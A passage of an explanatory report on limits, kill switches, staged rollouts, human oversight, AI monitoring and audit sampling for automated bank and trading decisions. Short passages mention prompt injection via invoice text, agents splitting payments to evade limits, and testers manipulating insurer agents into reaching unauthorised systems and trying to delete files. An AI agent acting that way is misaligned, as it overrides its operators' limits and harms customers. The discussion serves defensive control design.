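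Britain lets banks take longer. Payments often arrive within seconds, but by law banks usually have until the end of the next business day to deliver them, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains. Since October 30, 2024, banks have been able to delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) interprets this as requiring an objective factual basis. An unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions, so a high score from a model that looks for unusual payments is probably not enough by itself, whereas earlier fraud reports about the receiving account might be.

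Suppose the invented bank operates in Britain and its model holds 10,000 payments a day. If each hold lasts two days on average, 20,000 payments are waiting at any time, and some are wages or deposits on homes. The bank must notify the customers and, according to the FCA, cover any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The bank therefore has a modest financial reason to keep holds short.

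Holds also work better against some scams than others. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims paid within an hour, while a substantial share of scams developed over weeks. A day's delay may give a hurried victim time to reconsider. Someone who has trusted the fraudster for weeks may assure the bank that everything is fine or, as firms told the FCA, pay through another bank. The FCA changed its guidance to clarify that banks may use the delay to try to dissuade the customer.

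A bill in the US House of Representatives would allow longer holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026). The EU is putting more weight on speed, and its planned Payment Services Regulation would strengthen real-time monitoring of instant transfers, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. However, PYMNTS's *Fast Money Needs Faster Fraud Checks* (October 2026) found that nearly half of firms could not detect suspicious activity in real time or within minutes.

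### Alarms and automatic suspension

Limits and holds act on one decision at a time, but some faults show only across many decisions. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts about unexpected trading within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor the trading. At Knight's rate of 1,500 trades a second, a five-second alert would have arrived after about 7,500 trades. At its average loss per trade, Knight would have lost roughly $0.9 million by then, compared with $460 million in total. Such an alert limits losses only if somebody acts on it at once, which Citigroup's monitoring desk did not do.

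A firm can remove that delay by letting the alarm suspend the system automatically, but then a false alarm also suspends it. The invented fraud model normally holds about 69 payments in ten minutes, and the fault cuts that to about 35. Suppose the bank suspends the model whenever it holds fewer than 45. If payments arrive steadily and independently, this rule detects the fault in the first full ten minutes about 95% of the time and causes a false alarm about once every ten days. Lowering the threshold to 37 reduces false alarms to one every two or three years, but also reduces the chance of detecting the fault in the first ten minutes to about 63%. Real payments vary more, so the bank would face a worse trade-off.

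The best threshold depends on what happens after a suspension. If the bank holds every payment, it delays about 700 a minute. The fault costs an average of £1.50 per payment (5,000 losses of £300, spread over a million payments), so holding them all makes sense only if each delay costs the bank and its customers less than that on average. If the previous model can take over within seconds, a false alarm does little harm, so the bank can set a sensitive threshold.

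Suspensions can also be narrow. ESMA describes stopping one algorithm for one instrument, market or client. The bank could similarly suspend the model only for payments to new payees, which would inconvenience fewer people if the alarm were false.

### The kill switch

In trading, a kill switch must also cover open orders. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of them immediately, on every venue. To cancel only the faulty ones, a firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm may combine switches and procedures across several systems instead of using a single switch, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

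A kill switch can stop an algorithm in seconds or less, but the firm keeps every share it has already bought. Stopping can also increase its losses. Suppose a dealer buys $100 million of shares from a client, and an algorithm sells futures to offset the risk that prices fall. If someone halts the algorithm halfway, $50 million of the shares are unprotected, and the dealer loses $1 million on them if prices fall 2%. For this reason, RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to plan how they will manage the remaining orders and positions. A firm might block new risk while still allowing trades that reduce its position, or have a trader ready to complete the hedge by hand.

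The fraud model needs a fallback, even though it has no position to hedge. If the bank switches the model off and releases every payment, it releases the 10,000 a day that the model would normally hold. If those lose £300 each on average, as the wrongly released ones do, the bank loses £3 million a day, twice as much as the fault costs. Holding every payment avoids those losses but stops a million payments, honest and dishonest alike. The bank could instead keep the previous model running, or use a few simple rules, such as releasing only small payments and payments to familiar payees. If it has prepared neither, its managers will hesitate, with good reason, to switch the model off.

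### Reversal and repair

Whether a firm can undo a decision depends largely on other people. Once two parties have traded, neither can normally cancel the trade alone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore requires trading venues to have policies for cancelling orders and transactions. It also requires policies on suspending a member's access. A lender can correct a wrong refusal by offering the loan later, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house.

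Repair is slow because the firm first has to find every affected decision, which depends on its records. Before it tells customers that the problem is over, it should also check that the correction worked, which Wells Fargo failed to do for years.

### Releasing a model in stages

A firm can also limit the harm from a new model by letting it make only a few decisions at first. When a firm releases a trading algorithm, RTS 6 calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring, even if the algorithm has worked well on another venue. The FCA found that the firms it reviewed released algorithms slowly, and some sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined the results closely.

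The safest stage is to run the new model beside the old one. Both score the same payments, but only the old model's decisions take effect. Staff examine the payments where the two decisions differ. With the invented fault, the new model would release about 35 payments every ten minutes that the old one held, so the problem would be obvious before it caused any losses.

Silent running can't show how people will respond, since criminals don't adapt to a model that has no effect. It may also miss faults in the connection between the new model and the payment system. The next stage is to let the new model decide a small share of real payments, such as 1%. In the fraud example, it would decide 10,000 payments a day and wrongly release 50 of them. The daily loss would be £15,000, compared with £1.5 million if it decided every payment.

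The total loss does not always fall a hundredfold, because an alarm that counts holds also receives evidence a hundred times more slowly:

| How the bank stops the fault | Loss with a full release | Loss with a 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm suspends the model after about 6,900 decisions | £10,400 (10 minutes) | £10,400 (about 17 hours) |
| The same alarm sounds, but staff take 30 minutes to respond | £41,700 | £10,700 |
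| Victims' complaints reveal the fault after a week | £10.5 million | £105,000 |

Releasing a change to only 1% of decisions does not reduce the loss if the bank needs a fixed number of decisions to detect a fault and then stops the release at once. It prevents most of the loss that would arise while staff respond, and 99% of the loss when the evidence takes a fixed time to arrive. Fraud complaints take days or months to arrive, so the bank should stay at 1% for weeks, even if the first day's results look good.

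Waiting also costs money. If the new model would prevent an extra £50,000 of fraud a day, each week at 1% costs the bank almost £350,000 in preventable fraud. A 1% share also contains few rare cases. If customers make a certain type of payment 50 times a day, the new model handles about one every two days.

The bank also has to choose the 1% sensibly. If it assigns each payment at random, a criminal whose payment fails can try again and probably reach the other model. Assigning whole customer accounts avoids that, though the sample may then contain few large businesses.

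### Suppliers, AI models and agents

When a firm buys its algorithm, the supplier may be the only one able to stop it. In ESMA's view, the firm remains fully responsible for a supplier's algorithm, and its contracts should let it monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. SEC staff let brokers use other companies' risk controls only if the broker has direct and exclusive control over them and does not rely merely on the supplier's assurances. Some firms in the FCA's review lacked a good technical understanding of how their third-party algorithms had been developed. They could still limit and stop those algorithms, because doing so requires much less knowledge than explaining them.

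ESMA takes a similar approach to AI. It describes firms that use machine learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA asks these firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible signals, including those from systems that can give different outputs for the same input. It also expects supervisors to assess how firms consider AI in their yearly self-assessments. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI for algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, so it is regulated mainly by the trading rules.

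ESMA recommends hard-coding limits within an algorithm where possible. This suits a conventional program, which runs the same check every time, but a limit can't be hard-coded into the language model behind an AI agent. If the bank instructs the agent never to pay more than £500, that instruction is only part of the text the model uses to generate its next step. The model will usually follow it, but a confusing case or hostile text hidden in an invoice might cause it not to. A rule in the payment system checks every payment against the £500 limit, regardless of the agent's input.

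The limit must also apply to combined payments, because an agent blocked from paying £900 may succeed with two payments of £450, just as a trader might split a blocked order. The system should add up payments by payee and by day, and the agent should not be able to change its limits or use another account to avoid them. The bank can stop the agent by cancelling its passwords and access keys, which works even if the program is still running. Staff also need to cancel any tasks the agent has scheduled or passed to other agents, and find any it left half finished. Even with these controls, a £400 payment to the wrong supplier could still go through because it is under the limit.

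### Testing whether the stop works

Under RTS 6, a trading firm must assess its own systems every year, and its risk management function must write a validation report. Internal audit, where the firm has one, must audit that report, and senior management must approve it. The assessment includes stress tests of the limits, alerts and kill function at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires a yearly review and a certification by the chief executive. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, says in *Market Access Rule* that this certification is based on periodic testing of the controls.

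The quality of these assessments varies. The FCA found that some firms left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing, and that some had poor testing records. It asked two of the ten firms to attest formally that they would make progress (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

To test a kill switch, an auditor might start with a list of every server, account and connection through which the system can act, and check that the switch covers all of them. Knight's engineers could have missed the eighth server again if they had worked from the wrong list. The auditor then asks who may use the switch, who replaces that person at night, and whether the switch works when the main system is overloaded or the supplier does not answer.

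The next step is to run the system under heavy load in a separate test environment, use the kill switch, and record when the last order or payment leaves. The auditor should measure that time at the receiving end, such as a simulated exchange, because a faulty system may report that it has stopped when it has not. The test should also show whether the fallback takes over, whether the system stays off after a restart, and what happens to queued orders or payments when it is turned back on.

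A timed drill tests the people as well. The auditor agrees on a scenario with a senior manager, tells nobody else, and has someone feed a realistic fault into the test system. Suppose the alarm sounds after 10 minutes, staff take 9 minutes to reach a manager with the authority to stop the model, the manager takes 14 minutes to decide, and the switch takes 1 minute. The invented fault costs about £1,040 a minute, so the 34-minute delay would cost about £35,400. A faster switch could save at most £1,040 of that, while letting the employee on duty stop the model without asking could save up to £24,000. Management should run the drill and fix what it reveals, while internal audit observes and measures.

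One successful drill proves little, since even after ten independent successes the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05). The bank can run the technical part automatically every night and soon collect hundreds of results, but drills with people will always be few. The test environment may also differ from the live one. For example, it may list seven servers where the live one lists eight. While a new model decides only 1% of payments, the bank can use the real switch on it during a quiet hour and check whether the old model takes over.

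## Can people supervise decisions made this fast?

An automatic limit works without anyone watching, but it can't catch a wrong decision that looks ordinary, so banks also rely on people. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, like the manager who signs off a car loan above the loan officer's limit. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, but does not approve each decision.

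The invented fraud model needs both kinds of supervision. Staff are in the loop for the 10,000 payments a day that it holds, which they review. They can only be on the loop for the other 990,000, which leave the bank within seconds. Reviewers would therefore never see the 5,000 payments a day that the faulty update wrongly released. Their queue would shrink by half, but a team that is usually behind might welcome this and not look for the cause.

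### What a reviewer needs

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB said human oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also warned against assuming that a person's involvement makes oversight effective.

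A reviewer who sees only "risk score: 87" has no basis for disagreeing with the model. To judge its decision, they need to know what the customer normally pays, how old the payee's account is and why the model held the payment. They also need enough skill and time to interpret those facts.

Staff at Knight Capital could have disconnected the router, but no procedure gave them the authority to decide to. Reviewers' incentives are easier to overlook. If reviewers are reprimanded for releasing a fraudulent payment but hear nothing after holding an honest one, it is safer for them to hold every payment the model flags. The FSB suggests measuring reviewers on the quality of their decisions.

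A person on the loop needs the same things in a different form. Nobody can follow 12 payments a second, so the person watches totals and alarms, and must be able to stop the system. Each decision affects thousands of payments, so hesitating, as Citigroup's monitoring desk did, is expensive.

### How many reviewers would the fraud model need?

If each held payment takes five minutes to review, reviewing 10,000 a day takes about 833 hours, or 119 reviewers working seven hours each. Payments arrive every day of the year, so if each employee works 220 days a year, the bank has to employ about 198 people to have 119 at work each day.

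| Share of payments reviewed | Payments a day | Hours of review | Reviewers at work each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 | 12 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 833 | 119 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 4,167 | 595 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 11,905 |

Even 11,905 reviewers would not be enough for instant payments in the EU, because a five-minute review can't fit within the ten-second limit.

The figure of 119 is also based on an average day. If the model holds 15,000 payments on a payday, the same team can finish only by cutting each review to 3 minutes 20 seconds. Otherwise, some customers wait until the next day. A manager under pressure will probably choose the shorter reviews, because waiting customers complain at once and the results of a hurried review may take weeks to appear.

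The bank could instead have people approve something that changes less often than payments arrive. The FSB describes a large bank where an AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three out of every four of the bank's rules on card fraud. With its help, the bank's fraud losses fell by more than a fifth between the first half of its 2025 financial year and the same half of 2026. (The comparison is only with the previous year, so other changes may account for some of the fall.)

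An analyst can spend an hour reviewing a rule and test it on last month's payments before approving it. But one mistaken approval affects every payment the rule covers, so the bank should release a new rule in stages, as it would a new model.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one of the few large experiments with bank staff. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

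The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Centre that ran the study. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants' own biases still influenced their choices. In interviews afterwards, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

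This is strong evidence that an ordinary reviewer does not correct a biased model, but weaker evidence about other kinds of error. Discrimination is especially hard to notice one case at a time, because each refusal can look reasonable even if the model refuses women more often than similar men. A reviewer might do better at catching an obviously odd payment.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested more directly whether experts notice wrong answers. In the study, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

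Experience helped, but even the experts missed more than half of the errors. The radiologists weren't rushed by banking standards, and judging scans is the core of their job. The study was small, though, and unlike a radiologist looking at a scan, a fraud analyst can phone the customer.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is a problem for banks, because reviewers of a better model see fewer mistakes and so get less practice at finding them.

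*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The problem may therefore be deference to advice in general rather than too much trust in machines. If so, a possible inexpensive remedy is for the bank to ask the reviewer for a decision before showing the model's score. This works only where the reviewer has the facts to decide alone, and it makes each review slower.

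### What override rates prove

Banks often track how often reviewers overrule the model, because the number is easy to collect. The FSB suggests investigating when reviewers always approve an AI agent's recommendations, and also when they overrule it very often, since that may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goals.

A correction rate near zero can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions or that the model is good. Suppose 0.5% of a lending model's decisions are wrong. A perfect reviewer who checks 200 decisions has a 37% chance of finding nothing to correct (0.995 to the 200th power), so a reviewer who corrects none of them may still be doing the job properly. Over 1,000 decisions the chance falls below 1%, so if the reviewer still hasn't corrected any, the bank should find out why.

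A high rate is no more reassuring. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 payments that the fraud model holds are really fraudulent. Two teams each overrule the model by releasing 9,000 payments:

| | Honest payments released | Fraudulent payments released | Frauds stopped | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect team | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| A team that picks at random | 8,100 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

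Real reviewers can perform as badly as the random team. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When judges used that power, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all the judges would have hidden.

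To measure whether reviewers improve decisions, a bank needs cases where it knows the right answer. It could slip 200 old, resolved cases into the queue without moving any money. If reviewers handle 150 of them correctly, their true success rate is probably between 69% and 81%. The override rate is still useful for spotting changes. If it falls from 90% to 60% in a week, either the model or the reviewers have changed, and the bank should find out which.

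### Should a person approve every important decision?

The case for human approval is strongest when a decision can seriously harm someone and the facts are unusual. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, calls human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. A model may not distinguish an applicant whose income fell during parental leave from one who is losing clients, but a loan officer can ask the reason. The EDPS (2025), the authority that oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues that automated systems should not make uncontrolled decisions that affect people's fundamental rights. It considers human judgement at stages from design to checks after a decision, not only in approving each case.

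The opposing view is that human approval is often a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and found that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green argued that requiring human oversight can make things worse by legitimizing a flawed system and shifting blame from the people who chose it to the employee who approved its decision.

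In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB similarly suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The FSB uses the term "human in command" for people who decide how much autonomy a system has, set its limits and manage its overall effects. For the fraud model, this might be a senior manager who decides that it may release payments under £10,000 on its own and who is accountable for any resulting losses.

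Accountability also has a weakness, because it can't stop a payment. Personal consequences will make the manager do a better job only if the bank also supplies the alarms and limits needed to act in time, because without them the bank has only decided in advance whom to blame.

Whether a person can approve each decision depends heavily on volume. When errors are few but could lead to families losing their homes, as with Wells Fargo's mortgage software, a bank can have someone spend an hour reviewing a case before it forecloses. But review would have helped at Wells Fargo only if the reviewer had recalculated the attorneys' fees from the original bills, because the fees the software used were overstated. In the fraud model's case, people can't approve a million payments, so the bank has to rely on limits, alarms and someone with the authority to switch the model off.

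### Can AI monitor AI?

The third position is that only software can check automated decisions fast enough. AI agents make the problem worse because a single task may involve hundreds of steps. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, about 18% of its tasks contain at least one error. A person who spends 30 seconds on each step needs 100 minutes to check one task.

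The FSB therefore includes "AI in the loop" among its forms of oversight. Under this approach, one AI system monitors another and alerts people, who remain accountable for the result. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with something similar. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings those regulators together, calls it "AI as a judge".

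The main objection is that the monitor may miss the same errors as the system it monitors. Suppose the monitor is a second model that checks the payments the fraud model releases, and normally catches 90% of the bad ones. If the two models err independently, the monitor reduces the fault's 5,000 wrong releases to 500. But if a third of the wrong releases have a cause that neither model can detect, such as a data feed that leaves out newly opened accounts, the monitor catches none of those 1,667 payments and 90% of the other 3,333. About 2,000 get through, four times as many as when the models err independently.

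Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying a monitoring model from another supplier may therefore help less than a bank hopes.

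A monitor is more likely to help if it uses different information from the model it checks. If the fraud model uses the sender's habits, the monitor could use activity in the receiving account. A simple count of held payments is an even more independent check, since it does not require any model to assess a payment.

Monitors also create work for people. If the second model wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 payments released on a normal day, it adds 9,900 cases to the queue, and the bank needs another 118 reviewers. The bank could let the monitor block payments without a review, but then nobody would check the monitor's decisions.

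### From "synthetic employees" to triggers for approval

The FSB's draft, published on June 10, 2026, set out 12 practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on managing AI from selection to live use. For AI agents, the FSB proposed limiting access to payment systems and requiring approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It also suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls as they use more agents, treating the agents as "synthetic employees".

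In a July 21 reply, GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, asked the FSB to keep the practices non-prescriptive and to recognise that AI can also help the people who run controls.

The final report came out on October 15. It still has 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), but the FSB strengthened the parts on agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, firms should now oversee higher-risk uses more intensively and set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

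The FSB also dropped the comparison of agents to "synthetic employees" and instead asked firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Some of the comparison was useful, since a bank should give an agent its own identity and only the access it needs, as it does with a new employee. But other controls on employees rely on them understanding what a rule is for and fearing the consequences of breaking it. An agent told to clear a backlog might delete it, which a clerk would know not to do.

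In an example from the final report, testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT. The insurer discovered this before the agents could do the same to live records.

A trigger makes human approval a rule that an auditor can test, rather than a general principle. Suppose the invented bank lets an agent refund victims of fraud. The bank might require approval for any refund over £1,000, any account whose details changed that week, and any step outside the agent's original task. It should enforce these triggers outside the agent. An agent that decides for itself when to ask will ask when it is uncertain, but many serious errors come from systems that give no sign of uncertainty, such as Equifax's scoring models, which worked normally on wrong dates.

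The bank also has to set triggers that send staff no more payments than they can review properly. If new triggers sent 3% of the million payments to staff instead of 1%, the same 119 people would have 1 minute 40 seconds for each. The bank could report more human approvals, but its decisions would probably be worse.

### When does the law require a person?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 22, a firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for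 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "solely". A lender might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign every refusal, and a credit bureau might argue that it only calculates scores and never refuses anyone.

After a bank refused her loan application, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to give the details, citing trade secrecy. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it was not. In this case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

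The judges were concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in applicants' protection. An applicant would then be unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judgment set no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. But it makes evidence about reviewers' behaviour legally important, because if a lender's staff follow the score in nearly every case, the score may count as the decision even though they sign it off.

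The effect on fraud checks is less clear. A payment that arrives two hours late may not affect the customer significantly, but freezing all of someone's accounts for two weeks, as Wells Fargo did, probably would. The recitals also mention fraud prevention as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would mainly help online lenders, who have had to argue that automation is necessary even though loan officers could make the same decisions more slowly.

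Britain went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to the rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act allows most automated decisions with significant effects, provided that the firm informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and signing off a decision without thinking about it is unlikely to qualify as such involvement. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

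The British approach moves much of the human work from before the decision to after it, which requires far fewer people. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 2,000 applications a day and 2% of the applicants contest the refusal. If each review takes half an hour, three reviewers can handle all 40. They have six times as long per case as the fraud team has per payment, and the applicant can tell them what the model got wrong. But they see only the refusals that someone contests. As the EDPS points out, people do not always know that a decision about them was automated. Even those who know, like the borrowers with wrong Equifax scores, may have no reason to suspect an error.

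## What can auditors learn from samples, and what does continuous testing add?

Customers contest only the decisions they suspect are wrong. Internal auditors can examine any decision, but they have time for only a few, so they check a sample and use it to judge the rest.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor picks n decisions at random and finds no errors. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

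The table applies this to the invented fraud model, which decides on a million payments a day. The figures assume that each check takes five minutes and that the auditor can recognise a wrong decision, although fraud may not be discovered for months.

| Clean sample | Error rate is below | Wrong payments a day could reach | Chance of missing the 0.5% fault | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
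| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 | 74% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 22% | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | Almost zero | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost zero | 2,500 |

With a clean sample of 60 payments, the auditor cannot rule out an error rate as high as 4.9%, nearly ten times the rate the faulty update causes. One wrong payment among the 60 raises that limit to about 7.7%. To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean cases, which all 119 of the bank's reviewers would need three days to check.

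The number of decisions in the population hardly affects these percentages. If auditors sample 60 of 10,000 car loans and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is also about 4.9%, or 490 bad loans. If software makes a million decisions, the same sample result would allow for up to 49,000 mistakes.

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for its bank examiners, uses the same arithmetic. At 95% confidence, it calls for 59 cases to show that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Its table stops at 1%, and examiners who need a lower rate have to ask the OCC's economists. For the fraud model, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong payments a day, twice as many as the fault causes.

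The chance of finding the fault also depends on how long it lasts. If it lasts a week, it causes 35,000 wrong payments out of the year's 365 million. An auditor who spreads 60 checks evenly over the year has about a 0.6% chance of picking a wrong one.

### Choosing which decisions to check

Auditors can find errors with smaller samples if they know where errors are likely. Suppose that all 5,000 wrong releases are payments to new payees, and that such payments make up 2% of the total, or 20,000 a day. A random sample of 60 from all payments would include about one payment to a new payee. A quarter of the payments to new payees are wrong, so a random sample of 11 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong release.

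The auditor has to guess the right group in advance, and the result applies only to that group. An auditor who wants a separate conclusion for each of ten groups needs ten full samples. The OCC also distinguishes random samples from judgmental ones, in which examiners pick the cases that look most troubling. A judgmental sample can be a good way to find problems, but examiners are not allowed to use it to estimate how common those problems are.

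Auditors can also give larger payments a greater chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the million payments are for £50,000 each and the rest are for £100. The large payments make up a third of the total value, but a simple random sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. If the auditor selects in proportion to value, about 20 of the 60 will be large. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that this method is common in financial auditing, where most errors are zero or small but a few can be very large.

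Sampling by value suits questions about money better than questions about customers. A customer who wrongly loses £100 is much less likely to appear in the sample than one who loses £50,000, even though the smaller loss may cause more hardship.

### Testing every decision against a rule

Software can check every decision if the auditor can write down exactly what makes one wrong. At the invented bank, every payment over £10,000 needs a separate check. An auditor can match the day's payments against the log of checks and list every large payment that has no check. If the list has seven entries, the bank broke its rule seven times that day, and the count has no sampling error.

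According to Crowe's *AI-Enabled Continuous Monitoring and Continuous Auditing* (2026), firms increasingly use such tests where the criteria are unambiguous and the data is structured. Its examples include checks on whether a bank's software screens customers against the US sanctions list, whether reports of large cash transactions are complete and on time, and whether staff documented their decisions on money-laundering alerts. Crowe is a consultancy that helps banks build these tests, so it has reason to describe the trend favourably, but the tasks are well suited to automation.

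A test of every decision is only as complete as its data. If one server's payments are missing from the auditor's copy, the test skips them and may still report full coverage. The auditor should compare the number and total value of the payments in the copy with a separate record, such as the ledger of money that left the bank. Somebody also has to translate the rule into code correctly, which can mean working out whether a rule about payments over £10,000 covers two payments of £6,000 to the same person on the same day.

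Continuous testing fails when correctness depends on judgement. Software can confirm that an analyst gave a reason for closing an alert before the deadline, but it is much harder to write a rule that tests whether the reason was good. A bank might then report that it tests 100% of its alerts when it has only checked that the paperwork was complete and on time.

A test also cannot reveal a mistake in the rule itself or in figures it takes as given, such as Wells Fargo's overstated attorneys' fees.

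### Measuring drift

When auditors can't tell whether individual decisions are right, they can check whether the cases or scores have changed. The usual measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. The analyst divides applicants into bands and compares the share in each band now (actual) with the share when the bank built the model (expected):

**index = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)**

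Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into three bands of risk:

| Band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The lender's index is only 0.063, even though the high-risk band has grown by half.

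The index is even less useful for the fraud model. The faulty update halves the share of payments that the model holds, from 1% to 0.5%. With two bands, held and released, the index is about 0.0035, far below the level that would prompt an investigation. The index gives little weight to changes in small bands, and the fraud band is always small.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, list other weaknesses. The customary thresholds ignore the number of customers and bands, and the index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period but not in the other. It also can't show why the population changed, or whether the model's predictions got worse.

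An ordinary significance test has the opposite problem, because with enough data it detects every change, however trivial. In one of their examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. Hardly any lender would care about this change, but a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%.

Two of the alternatives that du Pisanie and colleagues discuss would have raised an alarm about the lender's applicants. The first, a weighted average of the change in each band relative to its normal spread, is 0.15, above their suggested limit of 0.1. The second, the largest proportional change in any band, is 50%, and the firm sets its own limit. Only the second would have raised an alarm about the fraud model, where the weighted average is 0.05 but the largest proportional change is again 50%. It is also the measure most prone to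 false alarms from tiny bands, so auditors would do well to calculate several measures and look at the bands themselves.

### Tests that auditors may check after every case

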